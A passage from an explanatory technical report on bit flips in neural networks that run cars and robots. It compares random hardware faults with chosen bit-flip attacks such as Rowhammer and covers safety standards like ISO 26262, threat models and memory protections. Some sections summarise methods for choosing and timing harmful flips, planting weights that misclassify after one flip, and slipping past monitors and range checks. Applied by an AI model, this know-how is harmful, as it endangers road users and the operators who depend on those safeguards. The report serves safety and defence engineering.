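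Their later work on DriveAV and Apollo compared random faults with chosen ones. They ran DriveAV 2,400 times in three motorway scenarios and flipped one or two random bits in the graphics processor during each run. They recorded no hazards, which they defined as the car coming within 1 metre of an obstacle or straying more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. The software crashed or hung in 7.35 per cent of the runs. About 46 of the faults (1.9 per cent) changed a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, and the car recovered each time. With so few cases, however, the true share of such faults that end in a hazard could still be as high as 6 per cent. The researchers also assumed that ECC protected the memory, so the tests did not include corrupted weights.

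For Apollo, the researchers used a statistical model of the car to search for the most dangerous faults. Each fault replaced one output of a software module with an extreme value for a single frame, such as full throttle or a missing obstacle. With 41 kinds of fault and 7,200 frames, there were about 295,000 possible combinations. The researchers used the model to select 561 of these and simulated them, and 460 caused a hazard. Nearly all the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian.

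The 561 faults fell in only 68 of the 7,200 frames. Some of these frames came as a pedestrian first entered the world model, when the tracker had no history to use. Others came as the car began to brake, or on a bend with no vehicle to follow. A scenario with no traffic near the car's path had no critical frames.

The search most often targeted the throttle command (24 per cent), the input to the feedback controller (18 per cent) and the type of obstacle *after* the software had merged the sensor data (15 per cent). It never targeted the camera network's own label for an object, which is where the truck-to-bird error occurs. An error is more dangerous once it is past the cross-checks. But the researchers inserted these values by hand and did not measure how often a real bit flip would produce one, so the 82 per cent hazard rate is not the chance that a hardware fault causes an accident.

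The cars also recovered from some longer faults. After 30 consecutive frames of corrupted throttle commands, about 4 seconds at the simulation's 7.5 frames per second, DriveAV braked and returned to normal. Apollo failed to recover from a fault of the same length because the fault began when the car had too little room to stop.

### Corrupted weights behind the wheel

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested lasting faults by flipping two bits in the weights of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and leaving them flipped for the rest of a one-minute drive. The car followed another at 35 miles per hour in four situations, such as a curve and a vehicle cutting in. They chose the bits by searching the 100 most influential weights for flips that would push the planned path forwards or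 sideways. In some runs, they waited for a risky moment, such as a short gap to the car ahead, before flipping the bits.

| Bits flipped | Moment | Forward collisions | Side collisions | Average time to accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% | – |
| Two random sign bits | Random | 0% | 0% | – |
| Two chosen bits | Random | 21.5% | 59.0% | 6.9 s |
| Two chosen bits | Risky | 24.5% | 61.0% | 5.1 s |

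Nearly all of the effect came from the choice of bits. Also choosing when to flip them raised the total accident rate only from 80.5 to 85.5 per cent, because a flipped weight stays flipped until a risky moment arrives. Timing mattered far more for the single-frame faults in Apollo.

The comparison with random flips is not entirely fair, because the random tests changed only sign bits, while the search could also choose exponent bits and often did. Flipping bits chosen at random would sometimes hit the top exponent bit, so the zero in the table probably understates the danger of random faults. An earlier experiment in the same simulator still supports the general pattern. In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022), replacing one random weight with a random value of up to 1,000 in magnitude disturbed the driving less than corrupting activations did.

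Zhao and colleagues chose double bit flips because the usual ECC can detect two flipped bits in the same block but cannot correct them. The attack or accident in these tests could therefore happen only if the memory had no ECC or the car kept driving after ECC detected an error.

OpenPilot is designed for a driver who watches the road, but the published results do not include a driver taking over. An alert driver might well correct the car within 5 seconds. Faults that steered the car to the right allowed less time, putting it in a hazardous position after an average of 1.3 seconds and in an accident after 2.9.

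### Lost frames and faults on real hardware

A hung or restarting accelerator gives no answer instead of a wrong one. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, report what happens when driving software on an Nvidia Jetson loses some of its camera frames. The cameras delivered 10 frames per second to a system with separate stages for perception, planning and control, and the table gives the share of drives it completed:

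| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

This system failed nearly half of its overtaking manoeuvres when it lost an average of one frame per second. DriveAV and Apollo would probably cope better, since tracking should fill such gaps, but the result suggests that a program crash can't be assumed harmless just because it is visible.

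Yuan and Kurdahi also flipped bits in processor registers during each of the three stages. Faults did the least harm in perception, more in planning, and the most in control, because fewer checks remain between the later stages and the wheels. This agrees with the Apollo results.

Their main contribution is a language model that writes such tests, which they estimate cuts preparation from 12 hours to 10 minutes per type of fault. The generated tests ranked the manoeuvres in the same order, but their figures were somewhat inaccurate. With 10 per cent of frames lost, for example, they gave a success rate of 62 per cent for overtaking instead of 55.

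Closed-loop tests seldom model the chip itself because simulating it is so slow. *Deep Learning Accelerator in Loop Reliability Evaluation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) connected a cycle-by-cycle simulation of an accelerator to a driving simulator, and the experiment had not finished after more than a week. Most teams therefore flip one or two bits in software, although a single hardware fault often corrupts more than that. Results also depend on the images used. *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages* (Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues, 2026) found that measured failure rates for vision transformers varied by up to a factor of ten depending on how confident the network was about the chosen images. A simulated drive in clear weather past well-lit cars may therefore miss the frames in which a small error would change the network's prediction.

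### Robots controlled by one network

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a single large network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the 8-bit weights of several such models. In simulation, three chosen flips reduced one model's success rate at simple handling tasks from 88 per cent to zero in 50 trials. With 300 random flips, the success rate still averaged 90 per cent over five random selections of bits.

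The researchers attribute the collapse to small errors that build up over about 200 steps. Their figures only partly support this. The three flips changed each movement by 0.105 on average, which the researchers call modest, but the model's normal movements average only 0.169. The longest tasks provide better evidence, because a single flip reduced success on them to zero, although the robot completed only half of them even with no flips. Models that refine each movement in several passes were harder to disrupt, requiring between 100 and 300 chosen flips.

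They also tested a real robot arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the unaltered model, 16 after 100 random bit flips, and none after 100 chosen weights were altered in software. The random flips were spread over the whole network and all bit positions, while 99 of the chosen ones were in the output layer and nearly all changed a sign bit. The effect of location therefore can't be separated from the effect of bit position in this test.

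A robot that leaves a block on the table has failed its task without causing an accident. In tests on recorded images, three bit flips reversed the gripper's open or close command in 99 per cent of steps while barely changing the arm's path. This result is more worrying because a robot with that fault would follow nearly the right path but might drop a heavy part on the way.

A system can still fail after a fault is removed. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) reports that the longer one of a robot's joints was locked before being released, the less often the robot completed its task afterwards, because it was in a position far from anything the model expected. These faults were mechanical, but a robot that has followed a corrupted network for several seconds may have the same problem after the model reloads.

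Other robots divide the work between a language model that plans and a smaller network that chooses each movement. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected random calculation errors into such a system while it played Minecraft. Both networks tolerated up to about one wrong bit in 10 million. Above that rate, the planner failed much sooner than the controller, which seems to contradict Yuan and Kurdahi's finding that control faults are the most dangerous.

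The difference probably comes from how long each output stays in force. The Minecraft controller chooses a new movement at every step, and a wrong step in a game seldom hurts. A wrong plan can misdirect the robot for up to 600 steps. In a car at speed, even a brief wrong steering command can use up the available margin. (Xie and colleagues give another reason, which is that the planner contains a few very large activations that make its normalization layers sensitive to errors.)

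### What the 10 FIT limit covers

Safety analysis under ISO 26262 starts from hazards. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is exposed to the situation, and how easily people can control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Each hazard also gets a safety goal, such as "the car must not accelerate towards an obstacle", and the parts that help meet the goal inherit its level.

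The standard treats random hardware failures and systematic failures differently. Random hardware failures occur unpredictably but follow a probability distribution, so engineers can calculate their rate. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or software. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that probabilistic methods are not valid for systematic failures, because software does not wear out. Engineers have to control these failures through careful development and testing.

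In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* lists the standard's targets for random hardware failures as less than 10 FIT for ASIL D and less than 100 FIT for ASIL C and B, though the ASIL B target is only a recommendation. The standard also allows an alternative method that assesses each cause of failure separately.

The figure of 10 FIT is therefore right, but Li and colleagues describe it wrongly when they say that ASIL D limits the soft errors of a chip to that rate. ISO (2011) describes the evaluation as covering "violation of the safety goal due to random hardware failures". Three things follow:

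- An error that the tracker or a second sensor absorbs does not violate the goal and does not count. In this respect the limit is looser than Li and colleagues suggest.
- Permanent defects count as well as soft errors.
- All the hardware behind the safety goal shares the budget, including sensors, power supplies and wiring. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit rated at 3 FIT, which leaves 7 for everything else.

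The second edition of the standard defines the limit as an average probability of failure per hour over the item's operational lifetime, according to *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018). Hardware typically fails more often when it is new and when it wears out, so a weak batch of chips could exceed 10 FIT in its first months and still meet the limit over its lifetime.

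For ASIL D, the standard requires designers not only to meet the target but also to show that at least 99 per cent of the relevant hardware failure rate comes from faults that are harmless or covered by a safety mechanism, and that at least 90 per cent of the faults that could go unnoticed until a second fault occurs are detectable or harmless. A chip with a very low failure rate but no error detection would not meet these requirements.

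Factories and process plants use IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of dangerous failures per hour. The rules for large aircraft set a stricter limit on failures that could destroy the aircraft, and require that no single failure can do so.

| Rule | Limit per hour | In FIT |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | Below 10⁻⁸ | Below 10 |
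| ISO 26262, ASIL B and C | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 100 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 |
| IEC 61508, SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| Large aircraft, catastrophic failure | Below about 10⁻⁹ | Below about 1 |

The IEC figures apply to safety functions in frequent or continuous use, such as a robot's stop function in a busy aisle. For functions that act less than once a year, the limit is on the probability of failing when needed. *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) criticizes IEC 61508 for calling the hourly figure a probability but treating it sometimes as a frequency and sometimes as a failure rate. For very rare failures, the three values are nearly equal.

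### One million vehicles

Suppose one million vehicles each drive 400 hours a year, or 400 million hours in total. At 10 FIT, the fleet has

400,000,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 4 failures a year

At 30 FIT, the rate in the earlier example of a partly unprotected memory, it has 12. At 10 FIT, about one vehicle in 10,000 would have such a failure over a life of 10,000 hours. The limit applies to each safety goal separately, so a vehicle with five ASIL D goals could have more failures in total and still comply.

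The 10 FIT limit applies to violations of a safety goal, while the 30 FIT in the example are wrong outputs from a network. The memory would meet the limit on its own if fewer than a third of its wrong outputs led to a violation, though it would leave little of that limit for other parts.

In the DriveAV tests, none of about 46 faults that changed a command led to a hazard, so the share of such faults that do is probably below 6 per cent. Applying that share to a rate of 30 FIT gives less than 2 FIT, or fewer than one hazard a year in the whole fleet. This is a rough estimate, based on brief faults in three motorway scenarios. A flipped weight that stops the car from detecting trucks for the rest of the journey is much more likely to end in a violation.

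It also counts luck as safety, since some of the 46 errors were harmless only because no other vehicle was close enough at that moment. ISO 26262 already accounts for how rare dangerous situations are when it sets the ASIL, so an engineer should not use that rarity again to reduce the failure rate.

### What newer rules add for AI

A network can also mistake a truck for a bird when the hardware has no fault. That case falls under another standard, ISO 21448 (2022), on the safety of the intended functionality. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles instead of replacing them. It covers harm from a network's ordinary mistakes, from errors in its development and from random hardware errors, but it does not set a new failure rate for neural networks.

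For industry in general, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 was published in January 2024. It describes how designers might use AI inside a safety function, or use a conventional safety function to supervise equipment that AI controls, as with the robot and the laser scanner. A technical report contains no requirements, so the responsible committees have been preparing a three-part successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

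In aviation, guidance on particle strikes is older than guidance on AI. Daniels lists a report from the American regulator, the FAA (2016), a certification memorandum from EASA (2018), and an explanatory paper in DO-248C (2011), which supports the main standard for aircraft software. The DO-248C paper advises programmers not to rely on data in memory being accurate, and the A320 case suggests this advice is still worth repeating. A neural network with millions of weights in memory depends on those weights being accurate unless something else checks them. EASA issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed more detailed guidance in November 2025.

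Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions redundancy and backup plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires them to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. It does not specify an acceptable failure rate. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 15 directly to AI safety components in machinery. For those in cars and aircraft, the EU has to write the requirements into its vehicle and aviation rules instead.

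The original starting dates were August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively, so a manufacturer should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

### Why attacks have separate standards

A failure rate does not suit attacks, because an attacker chooses which bits to flip and because a rate is meant for failures that occur at a fairly steady pace. The rate of attacks is zero until somebody finds a method that works, and then the method may affect every vehicle with the same software. If an attacker used one method on 1 per cent of a million vehicles in an afternoon, 10,000 would fail together, whereas a rate of 10 FIT would mean 4 failures a year across the same fleet. The attacker could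 also wait for a short gap to the car ahead, as Zhao and colleagues did in simulation.

ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. Engineers estimate how much damage an attack would do and how feasible it is, instead of a probability per hour. They can judge feasibility by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. A laser attack on a car's processor would score low for feasibility, and an attack by software already running on the same computer would score higher.

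IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels by the kind of threat a system should withstand. The lowest level covers accidental misuse, the next two cover deliberate attacks with simple and then sophisticated means, and the highest covers attackers with extensive resources and specialized skills. A plant operator can give different zones different levels, such as a higher one for the robot control network than for the office computers.

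Safety analysis and security analysis overlap where an attack could cause physical harm. IEC 61508 calls for a security threat analysis if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, but it leaves the method to other standards.

Unlike failure rates, feasibility ratings also become outdated when new attacks are published. An engineer who rated Rowhammer a low risk for an Nvidia A6000 card with ECC in July 2025 would have had to revise that rating 13 months later, when GPUThor appeared, although the card had not changed.

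## What researchers assume about faults and attackers

Anyone who designs a protection for a neural network first has to decide what it must withstand. For accidents, researchers write a fault model, a description of which faults occur, where and how many. For attacks, they write a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can reach and wants. These descriptions often take up less than a page of a paper, but a protection that works perfectly under its designers' assumptions can fail completely under different ones.

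### Accidental faults

The narrowest common fault model allows one brief fault in a small part of the chip. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) used it in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* to test Ranger, their software that clamps values inside a network to the limits seen in fault-free operation. They assume at most one bit flip per run, in the arithmetic units or in the pipeline registers that hold numbers between steps of a calculation. They also assume that ECC or parity (a check bit that reveals a single flip) protects main memory, caches and registers. They leave out control logic because it occupies little of the chip's area.

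Range restriction works very well under this model because clamping catches the rare enormous error that a single flip can cause. Clamping would not help against a large number of moderate errors that stay within the limits.

Assuming one bit flip per run is reasonable for particle strikes at ground level, and the assumption remains common. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for getting accurate failure rates from fewer fault injections, still uses it. Whether to assume that memory has error-correcting code (ECC) depends on the machine. Meta's MTIA 2i accelerator, for example, went into service before the company had decided whether to use ECC. Control logic takes up little of the chip's area, but that is a poor reason to ignore it, because a single scheduling fault can corrupt a whole block of numbers.

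Chen, Li and Pattabiraman cite earlier studies in which multiple flips spread through programs much as single flips do, and also tested Ranger with several flips at once. The neutron-beam comparison described earlier suggests otherwise, because single flips alone caused critical errors far less often than the beam did.

Other researchers set an error rate instead of a number of faults. *ZOBNN* (2024), which proposes a design for networks whose weights have only two possible values, flips each bit in memory with a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. These rates come from experiments in which engineers lowered the voltage of on-chip memory to 0.7 volts, or refreshed main memory every 1 to 10 seconds instead of the usual 64 milliseconds.

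Researchers pay less attention to permanent defects. *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (2023) mentions two studies that used reconfigurable chips to test persistent faults in data paths and control logic, but it treats a soft error as a bit flip in its own tests. This omission matters because a defective circuit can repeat its error, and Meta now finds silent corruption far more common than it used to be.

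Faults that repeat are a particular problem for protections that rerun a calculation. In *DeepDyve*, Li and colleagues use a small second network to check the main one. If their answers differ, the main network runs again and its new answer is final, whether or not it matches the small network's. This works only if the fault has gone by then. The researchers argue that natural faults are too rare to occur twice in a row, and that an attacker using Rowhammer would need several minutes to prepare each attempt.

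However, their model also covers faults in stored weights, which running the network again does not correct. Suppose a flipped weight makes the main network label a truck as a bird. The small network outputs "truck", so the main network runs again with the same bad weight, outputs "bird" again, and the car accepts it. A defective multiplier could have the same effect, as could the damage from the pulses that disabled the Neural Compute Stick 2 until someone reloaded the model. An alarm that counted repeated disagreements would help in these cases.

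### What attackers know and can reach

Papers that propose a defence usually assume a very well-informed attacker. *DeepNcode* (2024), which protects weights by storing them in a special code, assumes that the attacker knows every weight, can find it in memory and can flip any of its bits. *RADAR* (2021), which checks groups of weights against stored checksums, also assumes that the attacker has information about the model. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) goes further and assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the compiler settings and how the defence works, but not the random numbers the defence generates while running.

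These assumptions are sensible for a defence, because a defence that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand an uninformed one. In a paper that presents an attack, they make the result less alarming.

A plant engineer can learn more from the attacks that these papers exclude. *RADAR* assumes that the attacker cannot reach on-chip memory or corrupt the kernel, the core of the operating system. *DeepNcode* assumes that nobody tampers with the routine that decodes the weights, because small devices usually store programs in flash memory, which Rowhammer cannot affect. But *DeepNcode* is also meant to protect against lasers and electromagnetic pulses. Attackers have used both to make microcontrollers skip instructions, which requires no change to the flash memory.

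Yan and colleagues rely on random bit flips being mostly harmless. Their software inserts random dummy operations that move the bits that would do damage if flipped, so that an attacker's chosen flips miss them. To support this, they reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps (points where a program chooses between two paths) in a widely used mathematics library. Only 85 of the changes reduced an image classifier's accuracy, and another 148 made the program crash or time out.

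That evidence covers one large classifier. In the CoarseHammer study, random flips alone often ruined the smallest network, so making a targeted attack random may not be enough to protect a network on a microcontroller. The defence also ignores bits that only cause crashes when flipped, which is reasonable for a photo service but not for a car that is overtaking.

Over time, attacks have come to require less knowledge of the network. Abumandour and colleagues point out that earlier searches for dangerous bits needed the exact weights and relied on them staying fixed, so they would fail on a robot that keeps learning from what it sees. B3FA, the attack in *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024), needs only some of the weights. The attacker first observes the processor's cache to work out the network's structure, then recovers some of the weights,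 estimates which bits matter most and flips them with Rowhammer.

CoarseHammer requires knowing only the network's structure, which is often public. If the structure is secret, an attacker might get it by timing the victim's operations from another program or by examining a compiled copy of the network. Keeping the weights confidential is therefore not enough to prevent sabotage. Confidentiality may still make subtler attacks harder, because CoarseHammer ruins accuracy in general and does not let the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gives.

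In their tests of number formats, Breier and colleagues assume a physical attacker who can get close to the chip that stores the weights, before or while the device starts up. They mounted a commercial pulse generator on a converted 3D printer and aimed it at a 4-megabyte memory chip. One pulse changed between 6 and 7.5 per cent of the bits, or 2 to 2.5 million of them, in a regular pattern that was the same on different days. This is very different from a single random bit flip. The experiment was not a complete attack, because the researchers copied the damaged weights to a separate computer to measure the effect. Doing so also avoided any ECC that a real device might have.

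The attacker may also be the supplier. *One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) describes someone who trains a network to behave normally but misclassify a particular image after as little as one bit flip. This person could be an employee who trains models for a company or someone who publishes the network on a model-sharing website. Acceptance tests would not reveal the problem, because the network classifies even that image correctly before the flip. Hommes and colleagues, whose attack also starts from a tampered model, point out that common methods for finding backdoors would miss their attack because they look for triggers in the input.

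### One model for accidents and attacks

Some papers use the same model for accidental faults and attacks. *AFarePart*, which assigns each layer of a network to a chip, lists insiders, malicious vendors and people with physical access as possible attackers, and describes pulses aimed at a network's most important layers. But its tests flip only the lowest 4 bits of 16-bit numbers, each with a probability of 10 to 40 per cent. At 20 per cent, this corrupts about 59 per cent of the numbers, but none by more than 15 steps out of 65,536. An attacker who could aim at a critical layer would have no reason to flip only such harmless bits.

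The model does not describe accidents well either. The paper justifies it on the grounds that flips in low-order bits are especially common in low-power devices. But a particle is as likely to hit a stored number's top bit as its bottom one, and low voltage can even favour errors in the top bits of a sum, because carries tend to reach those bits last.

Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, have a better reason to combine random faults and attacks. Their hardware monitor checks each layer's activations for unusual patterns, which are worth detecting whatever caused them. They also tested random and chosen bit flips separately, including flips by an attacker who knew about the monitor and tried to avoid it.

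The difficulty is keeping the monitor itself safe. Rahaman and colleagues include lasers, electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches among the possible attacks, but they argue mainly that the monitor is safe from Rowhammer, because it uses a few kilobytes of on-chip memory instead of DRAM. A pulse or a particle can affect on-chip memory too. Rahaman and colleagues suggest keeping three copies of the monitor's decision circuit and adding ECC to its memory. This would add little overhead and should work against isolated flips, but a wide pulse might disturb all three copies at once. They exclude attackers who probe the chip, take over its trusted firmware or add malicious circuits during manufacturing.

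The table compares the main models. A bit flip in a stored weight lasts until the weight is rewritten, even if a paper doesn't mention this.

| Study | Where faults strike | How many | How long they last | What the attacker knows | Access needed | What counts as harm | Protection it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Li and Pattabiraman | Arithmetic units, pipeline registers | One bit per run | One run | – | – | Wrong output | Range restriction |
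| *ZOBNN* | All memory bits | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | During inference | – | – | Lost accuracy | Two-valued weights |
| Esposito and colleagues | Registers, arithmetic units | One stuck bit | Permanently | – | – | Lost accuracy | Limits on activations |
| *AFarePart* | Low bits of weights and activations | 10–40% of those bits | Briefly | Not specified | Physical, insider or supplier | Lost accuracy | Choice of chip for each layer |
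| *DeepDyve* | Arithmetic units, buffers, memory | Random or chosen bits | Gone by the next run | Everything | Not specified | Changed label | Checking network and second run |
| *BARE-AI* | Stored weights | Single flips to bursts | Until repaired | Everything, including the defence | Program on the same machine | Abnormal behaviour | Activation monitor |
| *DeepNcode* | Stored weights | Any chosen bits | Until rewritten | Everything | Ordinary program on the same machine | Altered weights | Coded weights |
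| *ObfusBFA* | Weights and program code | A few chosen bits | Until rewritten | Everything but the random numbers | Ordinary program on the same machine | Lost accuracy or chosen errors | Random dummy operations |
| B3FA | Stored weights | Chosen bits | Until rewritten | Structure and some weights | Program on the same machine | Wrong answers | None (attack) |
| CoarseHammer | High-precision values | Any of their bits | Until rewritten | Structure only | Ordinary program on the same machine | Accuracy of guessing | None (attack) |
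| Breier and colleagues | Memory chip | 6–7.5% of bits | Until rewritten | Location of the chip | Physical, by startup | Lost accuracy | Choice of number format |
| *One-bit Flip is All You Need* | Stored weights | Ideally one bit | Until rewritten | Everything | Supplier or insider, plus a way to flip bits | Chosen image gets chosen label | None (attack) |
| Hommes and colleagues | Values inside the network | One repeatable pattern | One inference | The tampered model | Supply chain and physical | Chosen wrong label | None (attack) |

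### The case against these models

*ZOBNN* tests error rates that make sense for devices that save power by running memory outside its normal limits, but not as estimates of cosmic-ray damage. Its lowest rate is one flipped bit in a million. At Li and colleagues' estimate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, memory that nobody rewrites would take about 5,600 years to reach that rate and 5.6 million years to reach *ZOBNN*'s highest. It would take about a billion years for a fifth of the bits to flip, as in some of *AFarePart*'s tests. Even at cruising altitude during the peak of the November 2025 solar storm, it would have taken about six days for one bit in a million to flip.

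The attacks face a different objection, which is that anyone able to carry them out could do something easier. Breier and colleagues note that an attacker who only wants to stop a device can cut its power. Someone close enough to a robot to use a pulse generator on it could cover its camera instead. Software attackers often have simpler options too. Galil and colleagues assume malware with write access, and such malware could probably replace the whole model. For this reason, *RADAR* leaves out attackers who control the kernel.

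Many industrial controllers also run only their owner's programs, whereas most Rowhammer attacks require the attacker to run a program on the target machine. The attacks are also unreliable outside the laboratory. In 2021, *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* described real-world attacks of this kind as "far behind" laboratory demonstrations, partly because many memory chips have ECC or other protection.

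*FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence. For the study, volunteers received software that ran seven Rowhammer tools automatically, which produced 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. The tools caused bit flips on 93 of the computers, or 11.3 per cent, even though the computers had a memory setting turned on that most effective tools need and that an ordinary program usually cannot enable. Earlier laboratory studies had found flips on 18 to 100 per cent of the memory modules they tested. An attacker would still need to take further steps after causing a flip.

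### The replies

Heckel and colleagues nevertheless consider 11 per cent enough to interest criminals. In 553 of the 1,006 tests, the tools failed to work out how the processor maps addresses to memory, so the memory may still have been vulnerable. The tools also had to work on any computer. An attacker can avoid that problem by buying one model of delivery robot and practising on it. Every other robot with the same hardware may then be at risk.

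The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attack called Phoenix also worked on newer memory, flipping bits on all 15 DDR5 chips tested, which were made between 2021 and 2024. Its developers said that chips already in use could not be updated and would remain vulnerable for years. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack on their test machines, but a plant operator would have to know to change the setting. Industrial equipment often stays in service for a decade or more, so several generations of new attacks may appear while it is in use.

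The best reason for an attacker to flip a model's weights when easier attacks exist is stealth. Cutting a robot's power stops it at once, and everybody notices. A flipped weight can leave the robot working normally until it meets a particular object, and the resulting error looks like any other mistake. Many devices also verify the model file's digital signature when they start, which would catch a replaced model but not a weight flipped in memory afterwards, because the file on disk is unchanged. An attacker who wants to damage a competitor's reputation or avoid investigation therefore has a reason to go to this trouble, but one who only wants to halt production does not.

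The argument about trusted programs is also weaker on shared machines, such as the factory workstation described earlier, which runs software from several suppliers. Abumandour and colleagues include edge devices with several users in their threat model. Physical attackers have the time they need when equipment stands unattended in public, although they could also use that time to simply smash it.

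The sceptics therefore seem right about a controller that runs one supplier's software in a guarded plant. They are less convincing about shared computers and robots on public streets, especially when the attacker wants the damage to look accidental.

### Why the same test cannot cover both

Suppose hᵢ is the harm that follows if bit i flips, with the protection in place. If accidents flip bit i with probability pᵢ, and flips are rare enough to consider one at a time, the expected harm is

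p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

An attacker who can flip one bit causes a harm of

max hᵢ, over every bit i that the attacker can reach

A protection that covers 99 per cent of the harmful bits can cut the first figure by a factor of 100 and leave the second unchanged. In one of the quantized networks that Abumandour and colleagues studied, the 8-bit weights held 99.8 per cent of the stored bits. An error-correcting code that protected only those weights would correct nearly every random flip but would not affect CoarseHammer.

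Random testing would also be unlikely to reveal the weakness. If a network has 90 million stored bits and 20 of them are disastrous to flip, a test with 3,000 random flips has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of hitting any of the 20. This hardly matters for accidental faults, because particles will rarely hit those bits either, but it matters for attacks, because an attacker looks for them.

Attackers also adapt to protections. Adding a check for abnormally large weights doesn't change how likely a cosmic ray is to flip a high-order bit, but an attacker could choose flips that avoid the check. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) shows how to do this by keeping every altered weight between the network's original smallest and largest weights. Testing a defence against earlier attacks therefore gives little evidence of how well it would work against someone who has read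 about it.

Defenses against attackers, in turn, may not protect against random faults. The random dummy operations of Yan and colleagues help against an attacker by hiding where the dangerous bits are, but particles strike at random, and moving the bits leaves just as many to hit. Even a successful test against attackers doesn't produce a failure rate to compare with a limit such as 10 FIT.

A complete proof is the main exception. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can alter any bit of one stored parameter, although they note that real Rowhammer attackers do not fully control where flips land. If their software proves that no such flip changes the outcome, it makes no difference whether a particle or a person causes one. However, the proof covers only faults in a single parameter, and an attacker who learns that one flip will not work can try two. The proof may be nearly sufficient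 for accidents, because two particles are very unlikely to hit the same small network before someone reloads it.

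## Protective measures and how well they work in tests

Each protective measure covers only some of the places where a fault can occur. An error-correcting code, for example, repairs stored numbers but does not correct a wrong multiplication. Designers therefore combine several measures, and the places that none of them covers matter as much as how well any one measure performs in tests.

### Codes for memory

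The memory of a modern graphics processor has 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, an overhead of 6.25 per cent. According to Ko and colleagues, manufacturers usually use them for the common code that corrects one flipped bit, detects two, and also detects about 99.6 per cent of larger errors. Another code of the same size can repair up to eight flipped bits that lie together, but it detects only about 87 per cent of the errors it can't repair. Manufacturers tend to prefer the first code because a detected error at least stops the program.

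Some faults corrupt more bits than either code can handle. In HBM3, a type of stacked memory, one defective driver circuit can corrupt 32 bits at once, while the code inside the memory repairs at most 16. During 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, Meta counted 72 interruptions from memory errors that ECC could not repair. This is an average of one every 18 hours, or about 3,400 FIT per processor. These interruptions were crashes, not silent errors, but a robot or car still needs a way to fail safely when its processor crashes.

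RangeGuard, the code that Ko and colleagues propose, instead divides all possible numbers into a few ranges and uses the same 16 check bits to protect only the range each number belongs to. In a simple version with four ranges, the first range contains every number smaller than 2 in size. Suppose the activation of 0.5 from the truck example is stored as a bfloat16 number, and a flip turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸. The hardware detects that the number has left its range, works out the original range from the check bits, and substitutes a typical value for that range, in this case 0.5. The repair is approximate, so an activation of 1.5 would also come back as 0.5, but an error of 1 is far less dangerous than an error of 10³⁸.

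In simulation, RangeGuard contained every fault of up to 32 bits when a block had only one, and one version also contained two such faults in the same block. The ordinary HBM3 protection repaired only 0.003 per cent of the 32-bit faults, though it detected nearly all the others. Without protection, the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.1 began to lose accuracy when about one bit in 10 billion was wrong. With RangeGuard, its accuracy stayed close to normal up to one in 10 million. RangeGuard slowed the simulated processor by 0.008 per cent.

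The simplified hardware determines the range from the exponent alone, so it would miss a flipped sign bit that an ordinary code would repair. These tests barely test that weakness. It matters little for random faults, but Galil and colleagues ruined ResNet-50's accuracy with two chosen sign flips. A designer worried about attacks should therefore keep the ordinary code for the weights, which RangeGuard allows because software can choose a code for each region of memory.

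### Repeating the calculation

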